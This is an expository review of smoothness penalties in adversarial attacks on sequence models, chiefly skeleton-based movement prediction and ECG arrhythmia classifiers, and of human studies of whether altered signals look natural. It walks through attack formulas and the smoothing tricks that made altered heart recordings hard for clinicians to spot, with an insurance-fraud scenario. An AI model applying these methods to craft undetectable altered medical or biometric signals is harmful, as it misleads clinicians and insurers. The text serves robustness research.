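# Smoothness penalties on adversarial sequences, and whether the results look natural to people

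## What a smoothness penalty is and what "natural" can mean

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. The best-known examples are photographs, but attackers can also alter sequences, meaning data ordered in time, such as the path of a car, a heart recording, a video, or a skeleton sequence, which stores a body's movement as the 3D positions of its joints in each frame. People watching an altered movement see how each moment follows from the last, so a hand that leaps half a metre between two frames immediately looks wrong. Attackers on sequences have therefore often added a smoothness penalty, a term in their objective that grows with the change between neighbouring time steps. They want the result to look natural to a human observer, but the penalty is a statistic of the data, and a low value does not guarantee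 that people will find the result natural.

### How an attack searches within a limit

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, define an adversarial example broadly as any input an attacker designed to cause a mistake. Most research uses a narrower definition, in which the attacker adds a perturbation δ to a real input x to get x′ = x + δ. The perturbation has to stay within a limit ε, usually the largest change allowed at any one point. If ε is 0.3, no value in the sequence may change by more than 0.3.

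To find a δ that works, the attacker borrows the machinery of training. A model has a loss, a number that is high when its output is wrong, and the gradient of the loss gives, for each value in the input, the direction in which a small nudge would raise that number. Training holds the data fixed and changes the model. The attacker holds the model fixed and changes the data. Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026), in *GENADA*, set out the two standard versions for time series. The one-step version keeps only the sign of the gradient and moves every value by the full limit:

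x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

The iterative version takes smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one. It also clips after each step, moving any value more than ε from the original back to that limit. For example, if a value starts at 2.0, with ε = 0.3 and α = 0.1, four upward steps give 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 and 2.3. Computing the gradient requires access to the model's internals. Attackers without that access can craft the input on a substitute model or query the target repeatedly, and in both cases ε still limits how far each value can move.

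This procedure does not constrain how the perturbation changes from one time step to the next. One value may go up by ε and its neighbour down by ε, which changes the difference between them by 2ε. With ε = 1, the perturbations +1, +1, +1, +1, +1 and +1, −1, +1, −1, +1 are equally acceptable. Applied to the position of a joint in a moving body, the first shifts the joint slightly, while the second makes it shake.

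Small changes are easier to hide in photographs than in skeleton motion. Wang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Robustness of Skeleton-based Action Recognition under Adversarial Attack*, point out that an image has thousands of values that can vary, while a skeleton usually has fewer than 100, so people easily notice a small change to a single joint. Changing all the joints together in a single frame doesn't help, because the body then jitters. They conclude that the size of a perturbation is no longer a reliable guide to whether people will see it. Gu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification*, argue the same for curves on a chart, where altering one data point is more like altering a whole line of an image than a single pixel. Size can be misleading for images too. *Is current research on adversarial robustness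 addressing the right problem?* (2022) notes that a slight rotation of an image is almost invisible but counts as a large change when the differences are added up pixel by pixel.

### First and second differences

Take a joint whose height over five frames is 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, and an attack that alters it to 0, 0, 6, 0, 0. The first difference is the change from one step to the next, a discrete velocity. Here the first differences are 0, 6, −6, 0. The second difference is the change in that change, a discrete acceleration, and the formula for it at time t is

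x(t+1) − 2x(t) + x(t−1)

which gives 6, −12, 6. A single altered frame has produced three non-zero accelerations, and the largest is double the alteration itself.

Other perturbations with the same peak of 6 receive very different penalties. A constant perturbation of 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 has differences of zero throughout. A steady climb of 0, 1.5, 3, 4.5, 6 has first differences of 1.5 and second differences of zero. A penalty on first differences therefore penalizes steady drift, but a penalty on second differences does not. Neither penalizes a constant offset, which is one reason attackers tend to limit the perturbation's size as well.

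How the penalty adds up the differences matters too. Suppose a joint has to get from 0 to 6. It can teleport, that is, make a large change of position within a single time step, or it can take six steps of 1. If the penalty sums squares, teleporting costs 36 and walking costs 6. If it sums plain absolute values, both cost 6, and the penalty has no preference between them. (The explicit aim of penalising teleportation comes from a 2021 study of two-person movement, Koren, Ke and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Interaction Attack*.)

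The penalty then joins the attacker's objective:

minimise A(x′) + λ · S

A is small when the model errs in the way the attacker wants, S is the roughness, and λ sets how much weight S gets relative to A. Unlike ε, the penalty doesn't rule out any change. A jump can remain if it lowers A by more than it raises λS. During the search, a penalty on the squared first differences of x′ pulls each value towards the average of its two neighbours, so it pulls the lone 6 between two zeros strongly downwards.

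There is no agreed formula for S. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a study of images, found no established smoothness measures designed for adversarial perturbations and proposed its own, one of which compares a perturbation with blurred copies of itself. Researchers also disagree about whether smoother perturbations are harder to notice. Gu and colleagues argue that people notice a level shift in a curve more readily than fast, fine oscillation, so their attack removes the slow components of the perturbation and keeps the fast ones, roughly the reverse of what a smoothness penalty does. Their argument rests on intuition about vision, and they measure imperceptibility by the overall size of the perturbation, so settling the disagreement requires human observers. The answer may well differ between a line on a chart and a moving body.

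### What the penalty acts on

The toy joint started from rest, so the altered sequence and the perturbation were the same numbers. They differ when the original joint is moving. In a small jump, for example, the hip might pass through 0, 3, 4, 3, 0. Its second differences are −2, −2, −2, a constant downward acceleration like that of any object in free fall. Adding the same δ as before, 0, 0, 6, 0, 0, gives the altered sequence 0, 3, 10, 3, 0, whose second differences are 4, −14, 4.

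A penalty on the altered sequence x′ is the sum of the squares of those last numbers, which is 228. But the untouched jump already has a penalty of 12, and a person who never leaves the floor has a penalty of 0, so the attack can lower the penalty by flattening the jump. Wang and colleagues decided against plain smoothing because minimising acceleration dampens highly dynamic movements such as jumping.

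A penalty on the perturbation δ sums the squares of 6, −12 and 6, which gives 216. An unaltered recording gets a penalty of zero however violently the person in it moves, which removes the bias against jumps. But this penalty ignores where the roughness occurs. A tremor of a given strength is penalized equally in the middle of a wild kick and on a motionless hand, though an observer would presumably see it much more easily on the hand. *Smooth Adversarial Examples* (2019) addressed this for images by fitting the smoothing to each picture, so that the perturbation follows the picture's pattern of smooth and rough areas.

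A penalty can also act on the gap between the derivatives of x′ and those of x. Wang and colleagues call this derivative matching: the altered movement should accelerate when the original accelerates, and by as much. In the jump the gaps are 4 − (−2) = 6, −14 − (−2) = −12, and 4 − (−2) = 6. Those are the second differences of δ again. They have to be, because differencing is linear. Writing D² for the second difference,

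D²x′ − D²x = D²δ

for any sequence whatever, and the squared gap is once more 216. Derivative matching in this form just is smoothing the perturbation. The equivalence fails only if the comparison is coarser, for instance between the total acceleration in the two recordings. An attack could then shift a jerk from one frame to another for free.

### Imperceptible, plausible, meaning-preserving

Researchers who want an altered input to look natural may want any of three properties. Gilmer and colleagues separated them in 2018, under different names, by asking what an attacker in a given situation would need. *SoK* (2024), a survey of the field, still sorts attacks by the 2018 categories.

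An altered input is imperceptible if people cannot tell it from the original. For example, a cardiologist comparing an altered heart trace with the original would find no difference. Imperceptibility therefore means little without an original to compare against.

An adversarial recording is plausible if people would accept it as real, whether or not it matches the original. Gilmer and colleagues imagine an attacker who tries to make a voice assistant switch off a home's security system, using audio that passes for an ordinary voicemail or television advertisement. The people in the room have no original to compare it with, so it only has to avoid sounding odd to them. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), writing mainly about malicious software in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, treat plausibility as a requirement separate from preserved meaning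 and note that checking it may take human judges.

An altered input is meaning-preserving if people give it the same label as the original. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past an automatic copyright detector. The pirate may crop the picture or film it off a television screen. Viewers notice the changes but don't mind, because it is still the same match.

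The pirated stream keeps its meaning, but the changes to it are perceptible and it probably isn't plausible as an official broadcast. If the recording of someone walking were replaced with a genuine recording of someone sitting down, the new recording would be entirely plausible but the meaning would be lost. A recording of another person's ordinary walk would be plausible and keep the meaning, but anyone could tell it from the original.

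Imperceptibility is the most demanding of these. If people cannot tell two recordings apart, they will give them the same label. Imperceptibility also nearly guarantees plausibility, except where the original already looks wrong. Depth cameras often record joints that tremble, and an altered copy that trembles just as much matches its original without looking like a real body. Wang and colleagues kept such noisy data out of their tests with people because viewers could not have noticed a perturbation among the jitter. In *SCOOTER*, a framework for testing altered images on people, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) take the opposite approach to flawed originals and ask only that an altered image look as real as others from the same source, including any quirks.

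Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Preserving Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition*, argue that natural movements are sparse among all possible movements, so a small change to a natural movement often produces one that no body would make. They judge an altered movement against the whole set of natural movements instead of against its own original. Smoothness penalties differ in a similar way, though they don't measure meaning. Smoothing x′ constrains the altered sequence alone, so it is an attempt at plausibility. Smoothing δ constrains how x′ departs from x, so it is closer to an attempt at imperceptibility.

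### Four ways of asking people

In a labelling test, observers say what the input shows. Wang and colleagues played a movement for six seconds and asked viewers to choose between its true label and the label the fooled model had given. This measures only whether the movement keeps its meaning, since a lurching, broken walk is still a walk. The result also depends heavily on the options offered. With two labels, a viewer who recognises nothing will be right half the time, and more often if the wrong label is absurd. Borji's image study, *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), offers the full list of labels and a "cannot tell" button, so that viewers who don't recognise the picture can say so instead of guessing. It also includes pictures with random noise of the same size, to separate the effect of the attack from that of damage in general.

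In a two-way choice test, people see two items and pick one, so guessing gives 50% correct. In *AUV-Fusion* (2025), an attack on shopping recommendations that alters product photographs, 100 volunteers saw 50 pairs for five seconds each and had to pick the original. A score near 50% suggests that the changes are imperceptible but doesn't prove it, because people may see a difference without knowing which version is the original. A score far below 50% is evidence that the changes are perceptible, because people who reliably mistake the altered version for the original can tell the two apart.

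Asking viewers directly whether anything has changed avoids that problem. Wang and colleagues put the original on the left, told viewers so, and asked whether the movement on the right was a changed version. Some pairs were identical, which helps identify viewers who report changes everywhere. Researchers also need items with an obvious change to identify viewers who always answer "no change", since those answers make the attack seem harder to notice than it is. Fazlija and colleagues, for example, mix heavily corrupted images into their sessions.

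Wang and colleagues also ran a preference test, in which viewers watched two movements together and chose the more natural one or said they could not tell. Both movements could be altered versions, made under different penalties. The test is a good way to rank penalties, but it measures only relative plausibility, because the preferred movement may still look unnatural.

Observers using a rating scale judge one item at a time. In *Bones of Contention* (2025), a study of attacks on skeleton recognition, participants scored the naturalness of 30 untouched and 30 altered movements from 1 to 5. Fazlija and colleagues use five steps from "definitely modified" to "definitely real" because a yes-or-no question would not distinguish a mildly suspicious viewer from a certain one. They call what they measure imperceptibility, but in the terms used above it is plausibility, because their participants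 need not see an image and its original in the same session.

It is a mistake to conclude that people cannot tell real and altered items apart because their ratings show no statistically significant difference. With few participants or noisy answers, that result is likely even when the difference is real, so it supports no conclusion either way. Fazlija and colleagues recommend an equivalence test instead. The researcher fixes in advance a gap too small to matter, in their case 0.2 points on the five-step scale, and then has to show that the true difference is smaller than that.

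## Two-person movement: penalising jumps between frames

The Adversarial Interaction Attack of 2021 is a good case to begin with, because its designers stated exactly what their penalty was for. Koren and colleagues wanted every joint in the altered movement to move continuously, so they made the attacker pay for abrupt changes and teleportation. The model they attacked watches one person and predicts how a second person will react. If the first person holds out a hand, the model normally predicts a handshake. After the attack it predicts a punch. (Koren, Ma and colleagues (2021) also presented a version, *Adversarial Interaction Attacks*, at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML.)

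### The recordings and the two models

Yun, Honorio and colleagues describe the recordings, known as the SBU Kinect Interaction Dataset, in *Two-person Interaction Detection Using Body-Pose Features and Multiple Instance Learning*. Seven people, in 21 pairings, performed eight interactions in front of a Kinect depth camera: approaching, departing, kicking, punching, pushing, hugging, shaking hands and exchanging an object. This produced about 300 sequences. Tracking software estimated the positions of 15 joints per person, 15 times a second.

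The frame rate and the tracking both matter for judging smoothness. At 15 frames a second, a fist travelling at 3 metres a second covers 20 centimetres between frames, so a big step can be genuine. Yun and colleagues also report frequent tracking failures, such as an arm that gets stuck or skeletons that go wrong when two people hug. When they tried to detect the interactions automatically, distances between joints gave 79% accuracy and joint velocities only 44%, and they suspect that tracking noise explains the poor result for velocity. Some of the unaltered movements therefore already contain jumps caused by tracking errors.

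Koren and colleagues split each interaction into two sequences and trained their models to predict one person's movement from the other's. Because the dataset is small, they used every interaction twice, swapping which person's movement was predicted. They kept four of the 21 pairings for testing.

Koren and colleagues attacked two models. One was adapted from DeepGRU, which Maghoumi and LaViola (2018) built to recognise gestures. DeepGRU reads the frames in order and keeps a running summary, which it updates at each frame by mixing the old summary with new information in learned proportions. Koren and colleagues replaced its gesture classifier with a layer that outputs a pose for every frame. The other model was a temporal convolutional network (TCN), which slides learned filters along the sequence. These filters cover only the current frame and earlier ones.

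A gesture classifier has a short list of possible answers, so an attacker can aim for a wrong one. These two models output continuous positions, so the attacker has to supply a whole target movement, frame by frame, such as a punch from the dataset. Someone then has to decide how close the prediction must be to that punch to count as one.

### The loss and the search

The attack minimises a loss with two parts:

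L = L_spatial + λ · L_temporal

The spatial part measures how far the predicted reaction is from the target reaction. It allows some slack, because a punch doesn't have to match one particular recorded punch to be a punch. Koren and colleagues write κ for the total distance they will tolerate over a sequence of T frames, and draw a sphere of radius κ/T around the target pose in each frame. The spatial loss is the distance from the predicted pose to the nearest point of that sphere. (Read literally, this puts a perfect prediction at a small loss and a prediction exactly on the borderline at zero. Presumably they meant anything inside the sphere to be good enough.)

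The temporal part is the smoothness penalty, with λ = 0.1. It acts on the altered sequence x′ and ignores how the original moved.

The search is the iterative procedure with clipping, a method known as projected gradient descent. It starts from the unaltered movement and repeats:

x′ ← clip( x′ − α · sign(∇L) )

The update has a minus sign because the attacker wants to lower this loss. The step size α is 0.03 and the search runs for 400 iterations. Koren and colleagues also report using Adam, a standard optimiser that sets its own step for each value, with a learning rate of 0.001. It isn't clear how Adam fits with the sign steps. Sign steps of 0.03 can reach the widest limit they tried, 0.45, in 15 iterations, whereas Adam changes a value by roughly its learning rate per iteration and would need all 400 to move it by about 0.4.

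Koren and colleagues altered only the depth of each joint, its distance from the camera, partly because this made the changes easier to draw. In this dataset, depth runs from 0 to 7.8125, and horizontal and vertical positions from 0 to 1. Two people could hardly walk up to each other in a space one metre wide, so these units are probably not metres, and an ε of 0.3 need not mean 30 centimetres. They describe their perturbations as 2% to 5% of the depth range, but that range covers the whole scene, and a body takes up little of it. If the range stood for four metres of room, 5% would be 20 centimetres, which is a long way for a hip to move.

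### What the 82 judges did

To set κ, Koren and colleagues ran what they call an informal survey. They took five of the eight target reactions and attacked the model at six values of ε, from 0.075 to 0.45. For each reaction, they laid out the six predictions in a row, with the smallest ε on the left. 82 people, including computer science staff and students, marked the leftmost sequence in which they believed the character was performing the target reaction.

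For kicking, 71 of the 82 marked the prediction made at ε = 0.15. Its distance from the target kick, summed over all frames, was 93.17, which became κ for kicking. κ for pushing was much stricter, at 22.77. For the three reactions that nobody judged, Koren and colleagues used the average of the other five, about 64.

The judges did not always agree this well. For handshaking, 44 of the 78 recorded answers went to ε = 0.225, which set κ, but another 29 went to larger values, so more than a third of the judges did not yet recognise a handshake in a prediction that only just counts as a success. Departing has only 56 recorded answers, and 26 of them set κ. For punching, 58 people chose the first sequence in the row. That might mean the attack works at a tiny ε, or that the model's prediction already looked like a punch before the attack. The row had no unattacked prediction to check against,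 and Yun and colleagues warn that punching and pushing are easy to confuse.

In the survey, judges labelled the model's output. Each set paired a reaction with an action, so the judges may well have seen the altered handshake, but they were not asked whether it looked like a real person's movement, whether it differed from the original, or whether it was still a handshake.

Koren and colleagues set two conditions for a successful attack. The prediction has to be recognisable as the target reaction, and the altered input has to look similar enough to the original to escape detection. For the first condition, they use a threshold, κ, based on human answers, and count an attack as successful if the prediction comes within κ of the target. For the second, they rely on ε alone.

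By that count the attack is very effective. With full access to the model, it turned almost all of DeepGRU's predictions into the chosen reaction at an ε between 0.225 and 0.3. The TCN needed 0.375 to 0.45. With a large enough ε, the attack succeeded 100% of the time on almost all target reactions for both models. Koren and colleagues also tested movements crafted on one model against the other. Those crafted on the TCN fooled DeepGRU more than 80% of the time for almost all targets, at an ε of 0.375 to 0.45. Those crafted on DeepGRU fooled the TCN about 30% of the time on average, whatever the limit, and they suspect that convolutional layers are harder to fool. So an attacker without access to the model needs the widest limits, and a judgement of naturalness would have been most useful there, because the altered body may be furthest from its original pose.

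### What the temporal term charges for

For each frame, the temporal term adds the distance to the previous frame and the distance to the next one:

L_temporal = Σ ( ‖x′(t) − x′(t−1)‖ + ‖x′(t) − x′(t+1)‖ )

The double bars stand for straight-line distance over the whole body, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all 45 coordinates (15 joints, three axes). The penalty counts every step between neighbouring frames twice, once from either side. This has the same effect as doubling λ, so counting each step once is simpler.

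With a single coordinate, the distance is the size of the step. Here are four movements over five frames, each with the sum from the formula and the sum of squared steps.

| Movement | Sum of steps | Sum of squared steps |
|---|---|---|
| Glide: 0, 15, 30, 45, 60 | 60 | 900 |
| Teleport: 0, 0, 0, 60, 60 | 60 | 3,600 |
| One-frame spike: 0, 0, 60, 0, 0 | 120 | 7,200 |
| Small tremor: 0, 15, 0, 15, 0 | 60 | 900 |

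As with the joint that had to get from 0 to 6, the teleport costs exactly as much as the glide unless the steps are squared. In fact any route from 0 to 60 costs 60 as long as it never turns back, however the attacker divides it among the frames. The spike costs 120 because the joint goes out and returns. So in one dimension the unsquared penalty charges for reversals and is indifferent to speed, and a tremor of 15 costs as much as a teleport of 60. (A penalty on acceleration would also separate the teleport from the glide.)

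The same problem shows up in the gradient, which the search follows. In the sequence 0, 1, 2, 58, 59, raising the third value from 2 to 3 lengthens the step before it by 1 and shortens the step after it by 1, so the sum of the steps doesn't change. The gradient for that value is zero, and the penalty does nothing to close the gap. With squared steps, the same change lowers the total of the two affected terms from 3,137 to 3,029, and the search would keep going until the gap had spread over the neighbouring frames.

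With many joints, the formula can fail to favour smooth movement. Suppose one joint has to move by 30 and another by 40. If both jump in the same frame, the penalty is √(30² + 40²) = 50. If they jump one frame apart, it is 30 + 40 = 70. If they glide together over two frames, each step is √(15² + 20²) = 25, so the penalty is again 50. Jumping together therefore gets the same penalty as gliding together, and a smaller one than jumping one frame apart. Squaring each step before adding would give 2,500 for either kind of jump and 1,250 for the glide.

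If each complete pose is a point in a 45-dimensional space, a movement is a path through that space. The temporal term is twice the length of this path, which depends on where the path goes but not on how quickly the body travels along it. A body that covers the whole path in one frame therefore gets the same penalty as one that moves along it gradually.

Penalising path length also discourages some genuine movements. In a handshake, a person extends an arm and then withdraws it, so the path is long but ends where it began. An attacker can shorten the path by reducing the reach. If the reach is towards the camera, pulling in the farthest point can cut the path length by up to 0.6 at ε = 0.3. This is a milder form of the flattened jump that led Wang and colleagues to reject plain smoothing.

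### Why the penalised movement still looked smoother

Koren and colleagues checked the penalty's effect by eye. They drew two altered inputs, one made without the temporal term and, below it, one made with it, both from an angle that shows depth. In the upper row, the body changes position abruptly from one frame to the next. In the lower row, this almost never happens, and when the posture has to change a lot, smaller changes in the same direction always come first. They wanted this gradual build-up, but it is odd, because the formula seems to penalise a sudden jump no more than a gradual change.

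Part of the explanation may be that the attack altered only depth, while the distance covers all three axes. Suppose a body moves sideways by 20 in each of four steps, and the attack has to change its depth by 60 over those steps. If the depth changes by 15 per step, each step has length √(20² + 15²) = 25 and the total is 100. If the whole change falls in one step, that step has length 63 and the other three stay at 20, for a total of 123. The gradual change has the smaller total because, combined with the sideways movement, it follows a straighter path. On a motionless body both totals are 60, as before. The difference also shrinks when the sideways steps are small. With steps of 2 instead of 20, the totals are about 60.5 and 66. In this dataset the sideways values run only to 1 and the depth values to almost 8, so the effect was perhaps weak, though not zero.

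Because the distance combines all the joints, a twitch in a motionless hand adds less to the penalty when a leg is swinging. A viewer would probably still notice the twitch.

The penalty could also have improved the picture by removing shaking, since every movement back and forth adds to the path length. Sign steps make shaking likely because they move every value by the full 0.03, so a frame that barely affects the prediction moves as far as an important one, in whatever direction its tiny gradient points. The penalty's gradient is also small. Each frame appears in four of the distances in the sum, and each distance contributes a gradient of size at most 1, so at λ = 0.1 the total never exceeds 0.4, however big the jump. That is still enough to outweigh a tiny gradient from the prediction, so the unimportant frames would settle near their neighbours. Adam would behave in much the same way,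 since it also enlarges the steps of values with small gradients. If this explanation is right, some of the roughness in the upper row came from the optimiser, and a search that left unimportant frames alone might have looked better without any penalty.

If both rows shared the limit ε and the starting point, these can't by themselves explain the difference between the rows, but they help explain why the lower row has no teleports even though the formula would permit some. The search starts from a recording of a real person, which moves continuously apart from the tracker's errors, and no value can end up more than ε away from it. The perturbation can therefore add at most 2ε to any joint's step, or 0.6 when ε is 0.3. Where the penalty is flat, it doesn't push the search to change the recording's timing.

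The penalised attack may look smoother simply because it changed the input less. Koren and colleagues don't report how large the perturbation was in each row, whether both inputs fooled the model equally well, the success rate without the penalty, or any number for smoothness. An attack that achieves less will usually look smoother. A fair comparison would match the two attacks on success, hold ε and the optimiser fixed, and add a third version with squared steps. It would also need viewers who didn't know which was which, for example in a preference test like the one Wang and colleagues ran.

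The only evidence that the penalty makes the movement more natural is this one pair of drawings, interpreted by the people who designed the penalty. The drawings are decent evidence that the penalty reduces shaking, but very weak evidence of how the movement would look to anyone else.

Their account of the handshake gives some reason for doubt. They write that the perturbation changed the person's action only slightly, but also that the model responds with a punch because the person's body does not stay straight, and they worry that a visitor could set off the same response by accidentally wiggling. They drew that example from an angle that does not show depth. A change in depth alone moves no joint in a drawing of horizontal against vertical position, so the drawing could look unchanged even if someone standing beside the two people would see the body sway.

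## Heart recordings: smoothed perturbations shown to clinicians and lay people

Koren and colleagues could only judge for themselves whether the penalty made their movements look better, but heart recordings can be shown to people trained to read them. An electrocardiogram (ECG) plots the heart's electrical voltage over time, showing each beat as a tall, narrow spike with smaller waves around it. A cardiologist can identify the rhythm and say whether the plot looks like something a heart would produce.

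Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, and Chen, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *ECGadv*, attacked neural networks that detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Both teams smoothed their perturbations and showed the results to clinicians, and Chen and colleagues also showed them to lay people.

Both teams used the same 8,528 public recordings from a 2017 competition run by PhysioNet, an archive of medical signals. The recordings come from single-lead devices, the kind found in smartwatches. Most last about 30 seconds, which at 300 values per second makes a sequence of about 9,000 numbers. Each recording has one of four labels: normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, other rhythm, or noise.

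### Why the changes show

Han and colleagues first ran the ordinary iterative attack with ε = 10, steps of 1 and 20 rounds. A value whose gradient keeps the same sign reaches the limit after ten rounds and stays there. Most values probably end up at +10 or −10, so the perturbation jumps by 20 wherever the sign changes and looks like a row of rectangular blocks when plotted. Han and colleagues call these blocks square-wave artefacts and say they are not physiologically plausible. In *Time series adversarial attacks*, which covers time series of all kinds, Pialla, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues (2023) attribute a similar sawtooth pattern to clipping. An attacker can hide the sawtooth by lowering ε, but then the attack fails more often.

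Much of this would not show in a photograph. Chen and colleagues demonstrate the difference with two lists of numbers between −1 and 1, the second a copy of the first with a few values changed by 0.1. They draw each list as a strip of grey squares and as a curve, and the two lists look much more alike as strips. A change of 0.1 is 5% of the range. On a scale of 256 greys, it makes a square about 13 levels lighter or darker, which is hard to see. On a chart 10 centimetres tall, it moves a point by half a centimetre and bends the line on either side.

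The spikes are more of a problem in a heart recording than in most other curves because the reader knows what the recording should look like. When Chen and colleagues penalised only the size of the perturbation, the altered recording had consecutive small peaks in several places, which they describe as almost impossible in a cardiac rhythm.

### Averaging the perturbation inside the search

Han and colleagues did not use a smoothness penalty. They built the smoothing into the perturbation itself, so that the search could not produce a rough one. The attacker adjusts a list of numbers θ, and the model sees

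x′ = x + (1/5) · Σ (θ ⊛ Kᵢ)

where ⊛ means replacing each value by a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. The weights come from a Gaussian kernel, a bell curve: a neighbour k steps away gets a weight proportional to exp(−k²/2σ²), scaled so that the weights add up to 1. There are five kernels. The narrowest covers 5 values with σ = 1, the widest covers 19 values (about 60 milliseconds) with σ = 10, and the perturbation is the mean of the five results.

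The weights of the narrowest kernel are about 0.05, 0.24, 0.40, 0.24 and 0.05. If θ alternates between +10 and −10, this kernel reduces it to a ripple of about 0.2. If θ jumps once from −10 to +10, the output rises through −8.9, −4.0, 4.0 and 8.9, so the largest step is 8 instead of 20. With all five kernels together, neighbouring values differ by at most about 3.3 for any θ within ±10.

Han and colleagues compute the gradient through the averaging to search for changes that still fool the model once smoothed. Smoothing only after the attack might remove whatever was fooling the model. They start from the result of the ordinary attack and run another 40 rounds on θ.

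The attack changed the network's diagnosis for 74% of the test recordings that it had originally read correctly. The network, which won the 2017 competition, had an accuracy of 88%. *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020), a Medical Xpress news article about the study's publication in *Nature Medicine* that year, described the 74% as normal recordings misread as atrial fibrillation. In the 2019 preprint, the figure covers all four labels, and the attack had to make the network read recordings of atrial fibrillation as normal.

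Many different smooth perturbations of the same recording can fool the network. Han and colleagues added random noise to an altered recording, smoothed the perturbation again, and repeated this 1,000 times. All 1,000 versions still fooled the network. The same procedure worked for 87.6% of the recordings they had successfully attacked. An attacker could therefore pick the version that looks best, though Han and colleagues did not try this.

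### What 62% correct means

Han and colleagues asked two clinicians, a board-certified medicine specialist and a specialist in the heart's electrical activity, to judge the results in two ways. In the first test, the clinicians looked at 250 pairs, each an original and its altered version, and decided whether the two belonged to the same class. On average they answered yes for 246.5 pairs, or 98.6%. This is good evidence that the smoothed attack does not change the diagnosis, but the test is easy to pass because someone who sees two nearly identical curves can answer "same class" without working out which class. Including some pairs with different rhythms would have shown how readily the clinicians answered "different".

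In the second, stricter test, the clinicians tried to tell the original recording from the altered one in 100 pairs made with the ordinary attack and 100 made with the smoothed attack. They were right for 95% of the ordinary pairs and 62% of the smoothed pairs.

Guessing alone gives 50% correct. If a clinician sees the difference in some pairs and guesses on the rest, a score of 62% means seeing it in 24% of pairs, because guessing on the other 76% adds 38 points. The same calculation gives 90% for the ordinary attack, so by this estimate smoothing reduced the share of pairs with a visible difference from 90% to 24%. These figures are rough because real perception is less all-or-nothing than the calculation assumes.

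The 62% is the average of two clinicians' scores. The electrophysiology specialist was right on 65% of 100 pairs, a score that someone guessing would match or beat about once in 600 attempts. The other clinician scored 59%, which a guesser would match or beat about once in 23. So at least one of them could see some difference. The preprint says cardiologists can't distinguish the altered signals from the originals, but its results support only a weaker claim, that the smoothed versions are much harder to pick out than the unsmoothed ones.

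The study also tested only two clinicians. Showing them more pairs would have measured their own scores more precisely, but it would not have shown how other cardiologists would do, and some might do considerably better than the electrophysiology specialist. On the other hand, the clinicians always saw the original next to the altered version. A doctor who receives a recording from a patient's watch has no original to compare it with, so the changes would presumably be harder to spot.

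*GenECG*, a collection of synthetic ECG images made to look like photographs of paper printouts, tested its images on healthcare professionals in three rounds. In the first two rounds, they told real from synthetic with 63.9% and 59.8% accuracy. The team concluded that professionals could tell the difference, and improved the images. Only in the third round was accuracy close to guessing, at 53.3% with a margin of error that included 50%. By that standard, the smoothed attack of 2019, which scored in the low sixties, would also have needed more work.

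Small tests can make generated recordings look more realistic than they are. *Reconstructing 12-lead ECG from 3-lead ECG using variational autoencoder* reports that three cardiologists sorted 50 recordings into real and generated with scores of 52%, 44% and 44%, and describes this as close to random guessing. But with 50 recordings, a score of 52% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 38% to 65%, a range that includes the 62% Han and colleagues found.

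### ECGadv: penalising uneven steps

Chen and colleagues wanted changes that people either could not see or would accept as natural. Their example is a cardiologist who alters patients' recordings to get past an insurance company's automatic checks. The cardiologist chooses an incorrect diagnosis in advance, and the attack searches for the least noticeable perturbation that produces it. Defining "least noticeable" for a curve is difficult.

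Because people compare curves by overall shape more than point by point, Chen and colleagues first considered dynamic time warping, a method that stretches two curves along the time axis until they match as well as possible. It was too slow. One round of the search took 12.28 seconds with it and 0.05 seconds with the measure they adopted, and each altered recording needs hundreds of rounds. That measure is

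d_smooth(δ) = var( δ(t) − δ(t−1) )

that is, the variance of the perturbation's first differences. The attacker takes every step from one value of δ to the next and measures how much the steps differ from their average. Here is what it gives for six short perturbations.

| Perturbation δ | First differences | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Constant shift: 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Gentle ramp: 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
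| Steep ramp: 0, 100, 200, 300, 400 | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0 |
| Hill: 0, 1, 2, 1, 0 | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 1 |
| Tremor: 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1 |
| Jump: 0, 0, 0, 4, 4 | 0, 0, 4, 0 | 3 |

Any straight-line δ scores zero, however steep, because all its steps are equal and the variance measures only how much the steps differ from one another. The ramps contradict Chen and colleagues' statement that when the score is zero, δ should be a constant, so that the altered recording has exactly the shape of the original. The variance is the average squared step minus the square of the average step. The first term alone would penalise a ramp, but the second subtracts exactly the penalty for steady drift. An attacker using only this measure could therefore tilt a recording by any amount without raising the score.

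Because the measure is a variance, it does not depend on the order of the steps, a property the paper does not discuss. The hill and the tremor have the same steps in a different order, so both score 1. A penalty on second differences would separate them, because the hill bends once and the tremor reverses three times. In practice the measure still favours slow changes, because slow shapes rise much higher with steps of the same size. Over 9,000 values, a hill with steps of 1 reaches 4,500, while a tremor with the same score never gets above 1.

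Normalisation limits the drift that the smoothness score doesn't penalise. ECG classifiers commonly rescale each recording to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and Chen and colleagues made their altered recordings keep both properties so that rescaling would not undo the perturbation. This rules out a constant shift, which would change the mean. A ramp can be centred on zero, but it normally increases the variance. If a recording has no trend of its own, adding a ramp that rises by one standard deviation from start to finish raises the variance from 1 to about 1.08. To bring it back to 1, the attacker has to shrink the whole trace, heartbeats included, by about 4%. This adds a little to the smoothness score, since the perturbation is no longer a straight line. A steeper ramp needs more shrinkage, so normalisation restricts large drifts but hardly affects small ones.

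A ramp still incurs no penalty in one case. If the original recording already drifts upwards, the attacker can add a downward ramp twice as steep as that drift. The result drifts downwards by as much as the original drifted up, the mean and variance are unchanged, and the smoothness score is zero.

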